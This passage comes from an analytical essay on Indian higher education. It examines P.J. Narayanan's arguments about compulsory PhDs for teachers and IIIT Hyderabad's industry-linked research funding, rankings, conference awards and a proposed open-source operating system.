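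He overstated the rule a little. In 2023 the University Grants Commission, which regulates universities, made the PhD optional for new assistant professors. But teachers still need one to reach the senior grades, so the pressure remains for anyone who wants a career. Sharma and Upadhyay describe the same effect from a different rule. They write that tying promotion to a points score for research, as regulators did, led to substandard papers and to journals that print anything for a fee.

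Narayanan also criticised ranking. He said that institutions and individuals are now constantly ranked on many measures, and that the weaker ones resort to "bogus publications and self-citation chains", in which authors cite their own work to raise their scores. Patents seem to show a similar pattern. Applications from Indian universities and colleges rose by 115% between 2014 and 2024, but few led to patents. Sharma and Upadhyay attribute the rise largely to rankings, accreditation scores and lower fees.

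This is plausible, but nobody here has shown how much of the misconduct comes from the rules. Measuring that would require comparing similar colleges with and without the doctorate rule, or the same colleges before and after it. Researchers at secure and well-funded institutions cheat too. Running a university without rankings is also hard. In the same year, Narayanan told EducationWorld that IIIT Hyderabad wanted to be in the world's top 25 by 2047.

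### A master's course for teachers

Narayanan had suggested an alternative to compulsory PhDs long before. In the 2011 letter, he and Deshpande proposed a master's course that would include enough exposure to research and could expand quickly to supply colleges with teachers. They gave the idea one sentence and did not specify the course's length, syllabus or cost.

Master's programmes could train college teachers much faster than PhD programmes. A PhD student needs an adviser for about five years, while a master's student might need one only for a year-long project. If each of the 818 teachers with doctorates in Jalote's second survey guided four master's projects a year, they would produce about 3,300 college teachers annually. At that rate, it would take about fifteen years to supply the 50,000 teachers that a million undergraduates need, compared with five centuries through PhDs. This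 estimate assumes that every graduate goes into teaching, which is unlikely while software companies pay more. The extra projects would also leave advisers less time for PhD students.

Narayanan wants more good PhDs and fewer compulsory ones, and the two aims are compatible. Research departments need people who can solve new problems and train others to do so, while teaching colleges mostly need people who know the subject and explain it well. When both require a PhD, college teachers who don't want to do research compete for a small number of good advisers, or go to a university that will give them the degree with hardly any supervision. Without that requirement, the good advisers could concentrate on students who want to be researchers. The average PhD would also improve, but part of that improvement would come from losing the weakest PhDs rather than from gaining good researchers.

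Dropping the rule would hurt students at the teaching colleges, who are the majority. A teacher who has done real research can bring new results into a course, supervise a serious project and tell a bright student what a PhD involves. A teacher with only a master's degree can do less of this. The Dataquest interview's headline also presents good research as necessary for good teaching. But a poorly supervised PhD brings few of these benefits, so dropping the rule would do less harm than the difference in qualifications suggests.

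Saraswat and colleagues recommend that regulators explore separate teaching and research tracks within universities, with different standards for hiring and promotion. Good teachers could then advance without publishing. But teaching could become the lower-status track, with lower pay and no time to keep up with the field. Departments that already struggle to attract good PhD students would find even fewer if most undergraduates never met anyone who had done research.

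## IIIT Hyderabad as an example of research tied to industry

Narayanan's main example of a research university outside the government system is his own institute, IIIT Hyderabad. In BW Education's *IIIT Hyderabad's Director Discusses Contributions To Technology & Research*, he called it "neither private nor government" and said its partnership model aims to combine the social purpose of government institutions with the dynamism of private ones. Central and state governments later set up 20 more IIITs with industry partners, and he credits his institute with the idea. Most of the available figures come from the institute's own returns for the NIRF ranking, but several are unflattering.

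### Research training for undergraduates

Narayanan told EducationWorld that over 60% of undergraduates spend two years on projects in the institute's research centres. Careers360's *IIIT Hyderabad Convocation* lists 109 graduates with an ordinary BTech in 2025, 64 with honours and 101 with a dual degree, which adds a research-based master's to the bachelor's. If the honours and dual-degree students are the ones who do research, they made up 60% of that year's undergraduates, roughly in line with his figure.

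In *IIIT-Hyderabad has the largest group in AI and machine learning in India*, an interview by Chakraborty, Narayanan said the institute trains students for the last job they will hold, 40 years after graduation, rather than their first. He said research teaches them to explore unstructured problems and learn by themselves, after which they can easily pick up current skills. In keeping with this aim, the institute "deliberately decided" against separate bachelor's and master's degrees in AI, he told BW Education. Students on every programme can specialise in AI, and close to half of the research master's and PhD theses are about AI or its uses.

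Nobody can test the claim about last jobs yet, because the institute opened in 1998 and its oldest graduates are only in mid-career. Narayanan offers the placement record as proof that industry values its graduates as problem solvers, but that record covers only first jobs. The record is good. According to NIRF (2026), 246 of the 268 undergraduates who finished on time in 2024–25 took jobs, at median salaries of around Rs 35 lakh a year. However, the institute admits very strong students, who might have done nearly as well elsewhere.

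The other 22 went on to further study. Over three years, 53 out of 684 did so, or 8%. This is awkward for someone who wants more Indian PhDs, because these students have had the early contact with research that the 2013 summit recommended. Pay probably explains much of it. A starting salary of Rs 35 lakh a year is about eight times the stipend of Rs 35,000 a month that the summit hoped would change students' minds, and inflation since 2013 accounts for only a small part of the difference. Some of these graduates may start a PhD after a few years of work, which the returns would not show.

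The institute awarded 17 PhDs in 2024–25, after 32 and 25 in the two years before. It had 195 PhD students, about four times as many as its computing department reported in 2011–12, although the newer figure covers all subjects. The number of teachers has grown almost as fast. The previous year's return lists 168 PhD students and 141 teachers, or 1.2 students per teacher, the same low ratio as in Jalote's first survey.

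### Who pays for the research

Narayanan told Chakraborty where the institute's research money comes from. A "significant portion" comes from the grant programmes of government departments, such as those for science, electronics and biotechnology. Another "big chunk" comes from public bodies with needs of their own, including the defence research organisation, the atomic energy department and state-owned companies. The institute competes for this money on its record, and the grants have specific goals and end dates. Companies also pay for research, and the institute adds some of its income from tuition fees and executive education.

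He gave no percentages, and the institute's returns to NIRF give totals but don't separate government money from company money. The table combines NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2025'* (2025) with the return for the following year. Spending includes salaries, running costs and equipment, but not buildings or hostels.

| Rs crore | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
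|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research | 22.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 | 33.5 |
| Consultancy | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Executive courses | 4.7 | 8.3 | 7.1 | not given |
| Spending | 72.0 | 107.6 | 144.4 | 137.1 |

Income from sponsored research, including government grants, equalled about half of spending in 2022–23 and a quarter two years later. It fell by 37% over the same period, while the salary bill rose by 19%. These figures illustrate the risk of having no guaranteed support from government or the private sector, which is how Narayanan described the institute's position to EducationWorld. A university in this position needs fees or savings to support its research groups in years when sponsored income falls.

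Consultancy, in which a client pays for advice or a specific service, brings in very little. The institute is "outside the government system" in that it runs itself, but by its director's account much of its research depends on public funds. IIT Hyderabad, a larger government institute that covers many more subjects, received Rs 133 crore for sponsored research in 2023–24, about three times as much as IIIT Hyderabad, according to NIRF. Narayanan likens the model to that of Caltech, MIT and Princeton, but those universities have very large endowments as well as federal grants.

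He supports public funding because university research serves society broadly, and its results reach people over time as ideas, solutions and products. He said that governments everywhere fund it for this reason, and that universities can't easily fund it themselves. This is a standard argument in economics. Companies will pay for results they can sell or keep from their rivals, and much good research doesn't produce such results.

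IIIT Hyderabad's work on Indian languages is a good example of research with both government and corporate funding. The institute's *Research Projects* includes a project to read printed text in Indian languages, which it leads with several IITs and other partners and which the electronics ministry funds. One teacher's list of *past projects* includes work to improve Wikipedia in Telugu and other Indian languages, for which the ministry gave Rs 1.5 crore and the charitable foundation of the drinks company Pernod Ricard gave Rs 25 lakh.

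### What companies get for their money

Companies can support the institute on different terms. The Kohli Centre on Intelligent Systems, which Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) set up in 2015, gives researchers the most freedom. DQ Channels' *TCS Grants Research Projects for FC Kohli Center at IIIT Hyderabad* describes an endowment for ambitious long-term work and a scheme to invite proposals and select the deserving ones, so the research questions come from the researchers. The grants can be small. The same teacher's list includes Rs 15 lakh for research on computational humour and Rs 8 lakh for a dialogue system.

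An endowment is a sum that the university invests so that it can spend the income indefinitely. The Kohli Centre has also needed ordinary grants. The Hans India (2018) reported that the company's foundation agreed in 2018 to give the centre Rs 33 crore over five years, or Rs 6.6 crore a year, with the aim of making it self-sufficient. At 7% interest, the centre would need an endowment of about Rs 94 crore to earn that much a year.

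In a joint project, the partners agree on the research question together, usually starting from a practical need. iRASTE, a road safety project, began in Nagpur in 2021 with the city government, the national road research institute, Intel and the carmaker Mahindra. The partners fitted about 300 city buses with safety devices that warn drivers. Engineers use data from the devices to assess roads and redesign places where accidents are likely. A similar project started on long-distance buses in Telangana in 2022. Narayanan named the partners but did not say how they divided the cost.

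He told Chakraborty that both projects had a "measurable impact on road safety", but he gave no measurement. A fair test would compare crashes per kilometre on buses with and without the devices, on similar routes and over the same months. Counting alerts would not be enough, because a device can produce many alerts and prevent few crashes. Until someone makes this comparison, it is safe to conclude only that the projects collected useful data.

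The Indian Driving Dataset, another collaboration with Intel, has a clearer result. It contains road data for training and testing vision systems in traffic that doesn't keep to neat lanes. Narayanan calls it the largest of its kind in the world and says researchers and start-ups in India and abroad use it. Intel gets data relevant to its products, but everyone else gets the data too, which makes the dataset closer to a public good than most company projects.

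Training for working professionals provides skills and income but doesn't produce research. Since 2005 the institute has let people from Hyderabad's IT companies take one or two of its regular courses without a full admission process, and Narayanan estimates that 3,000 to 4,000 have done so. It also sells executive courses, which had 870 participants in 2023–24 and earned Rs 7.1 crore, or about Rs 82,000 per participant. The institute sets the syllabus with employers' needs in mind and can spend the surplus on research it chooses, so the courses may give it more academic freedom than a research contract of the same value.

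### The summit's proposals for industry

Participants in the 2013 summit also asked companies to help train PhD students. They wanted employers to give staff the time and money to take a PhD while keeping their jobs, and universities to make admission more flexible, since people in mid-career may do badly in competitive examinations. Other employees would leave work to study full time, perhaps with a company's support.

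IIIT Hyderabad's figures suggest that part-time PhD study can work. Part-time students received 33 of its 96 PhDs in the four years to 2024–25, although they were only about a quarter of those enrolled at the end of that period. Some of them may be full-time students who took a job before they finished, so the figures don't show how well people do if they start part time while employed. An employee brings a real problem to work on and has a salary, so the low stipend doesn't matter. But a busy employer can withdraw the promised study time at any point, and the university can do little about it.

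Company researchers would also co-supervise students. According to ACM India, this could reduce the shortage of advisers "immediately", which few of the report's other proposals could do. A recent case at master's level shows what such co-supervision might look like. Kunal Bhosikar, a dual-degree student, developed a way to simplify three-dimensional computer models under a company scientist during an internship at TCS Research. He presented it at a workshop in 2026 and won a prize, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *IIIT-H’s Participation At Prestigious CVPR Conference Puts CVIT In Clear Focus* (2026).

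So at least one company has let a student publish, but one case doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders can't see the work that companies keep secret. Restrictions on publishing are especially hard on PhD students, because a thesis needs published results and a company may want to patent them or keep them confidential. On intellectual property, the summit asked both sides only for "clarity" and "flexibility". Proposing terms would have helped. For example, the company could have a few months to file a patent or remove its own confidential data, after which it could not stop publication.

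Short-term topics are probably the more common danger. IIIT Hyderabad's research office tells companies that sponsored research suits "very specific requirements" and typically lasts one to three years. A PhD takes about five years, so a student who depends on such contracts would need two or more in a row, on topics close enough to make one thesis. Companies can also support a broad research area, or pay for a laboratory or a professor's post, and these options suit PhD students much better.

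The summit's participants also wanted companies and universities to build joint research centres, and cited Germany's Fraunhofer institutes as a model. These institutes do applied research under contract for companies and public bodies, but they also receive regular state funding, which lets them keep staff and prepare for problems that no client has raised yet. IIIT Hyderabad has contracts but no such funding, so copying only the contract work from the German model would add to the pressure for quick results.

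All these arrangements also help companies to recruit. The participants hoped that teachers would spend sabbaticals (paid research leave) in industry and return with new problems, and they asked companies to advertise their jobs to PhD students. Better careers should attract more students to the PhD. But some teachers will stay in industry, and universities will also lose more graduates to it. The best protection is to make it easy to return to a university. The participants complained that many universities set strict age limits for new assistant professors and gave no credit for industrial experience, rules that could be dropped at almost no cost.

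### Rankings, prizes and papers

Narayanan told EducationWorld that IIIT Hyderabad aimed to be in the world's top 25 by 2047, and that it was already first in India and about 100th in the world in AI. He did not name the ranking or say whether the target was for AI alone. He may have meant CSRankings, a website that ranks computing departments by their papers at selected conferences. If so, the ranking strongly favours large departments, because it does not adjust for the number of faculty. He also says the institute has by far the largest AI group in India, so first place in such a ranking would be unsurprising.

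The institute ranks much lower in computer science as a whole. It was in the 551–600 band of the 2026 QS subject rankings, up from 601–650 the year before, according to IIIT Hyderabad (2026). QS relies heavily on surveys of academics and employers, which favour large, old and famous universities, so this probably understates the institute's research. Both results can be right, since a department may publish a lot in AI and still be little known abroad, but "about 100th" on its own gives too favourable a picture.

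Reports of prizes also need careful reading. *IIIT, Hyderabad Bags Top Honours at CVPR AI Conference* (Dammala, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the institute had won a best paper award and a runner-up award at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. Both awards came from workshops, which are small specialist meetings held alongside the main conference that give their own prizes. CVPR had 153 workshops that year (CVPR, 2026). The main conference accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions, and its best paper award went to a team from Oxford and Google DeepMind. A paper from the Indian Institute of Science was one of 15 finalists for that award (IISc, 2026).

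The institute's longer account names the workshops. It describes one new paper at the main conference, on generating images in which some objects partly hide others, and three in a new "Findings" track for solid work that may be less novel. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *IIIT-H's Research That's Headed To NeurIPS 2026* (2026) reported on work for NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, including a model that finds and outlines the parts of an object from a written description. This is respectable output, especially since most of the institute's researchers at CVPR were undergraduates or master's students.

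Vaibhav Agrawal, whose paper was in the main conference, had met his future PhD adviser at CVPR a year earlier and has now started a PhD in Germany. Darshan Singh, who won the workshop's best paper award, is a predoctoral researcher at Google DeepMind. Both careers reflect well on the training and show how success at conferences can add to the brain drain.

None of this shows that the institute could train a frontier model, one that matches the most capable AI systems. A conference paper has to establish one new idea, often with an existing model and a modest number of chips. Singh's paper, for example, adapted CLIP, a model OpenAI had already trained to connect images with text, with the goal of needing little data. Training a frontier model takes good researchers, vast amounts of data, many thousands of chips running for months, and a large team of engineers to keep the chips working. It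 can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute spent Rs 14 crore, under $2 million, on equipment and software for all its laboratories in 2024–25, which is too little to build such a model.

### Open-source software and its upkeep

Narayanan warned about India's technological dependence in *Independence in the Age of Algorithms*, an Independence Day speech in August 2025 and one of his last as director. He said that a few companies, nearly all from one country, control the systems behind India's banks, power and transport. These companies could switch off their cloud or AI services out of malice or on a government's orders. India, he said, has no operating system, database or compiler (the program that turns code into a form machines can run) under its own control.

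He proposed building an operating system from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. He thought fifty professionals could produce one "in a few months", with every bit of the code known and verified. The hard part would be maintaining and improving it for years, which would be worthwhile only if enough users accepted a system "a little behind" the best. He thought the task was too big for one institution but possible for many together, and said only the will was lacking.

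The estimate is plausible for assembling a system but much too low for verifying one. The core of Linux, the obvious starting point, has about 40 million lines of code. To check it all in six months, fifty people would each have to review over 6,000 lines a day, which nobody can do properly by hand. Much of that code supports particular hardware, so a version for a few types of machine could leave most of it out. India already has some experience. C-DAC, a state computing centre, has issued a Linux-based system called BOSS since the 2000s, but few people outside government have used it, which rather supports Narayanan's point about upkeep.

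He also conceded that control now lies mainly in the cloud and in data, even where the software is open. An Indian operating system would not keep a bank running if the bank's foreign cloud provider cut off service. India would also need its own data centres and services, which cost far more than 50 salaries.

Upkeep is also poorly suited to how universities are funded. It has no end date, yields few papers and needs permanent staff, whereas students leave and sponsored projects end in one to three years. Employing 50 people at the pay of IIIT Hyderabad's new graduates would cost about Rs 17 crore a year, half of what the institute received for all its sponsored research in 2024–25. Split among twenty institutions, that would be less than Rs 1 crore each. Narayanan did not say who should pay.
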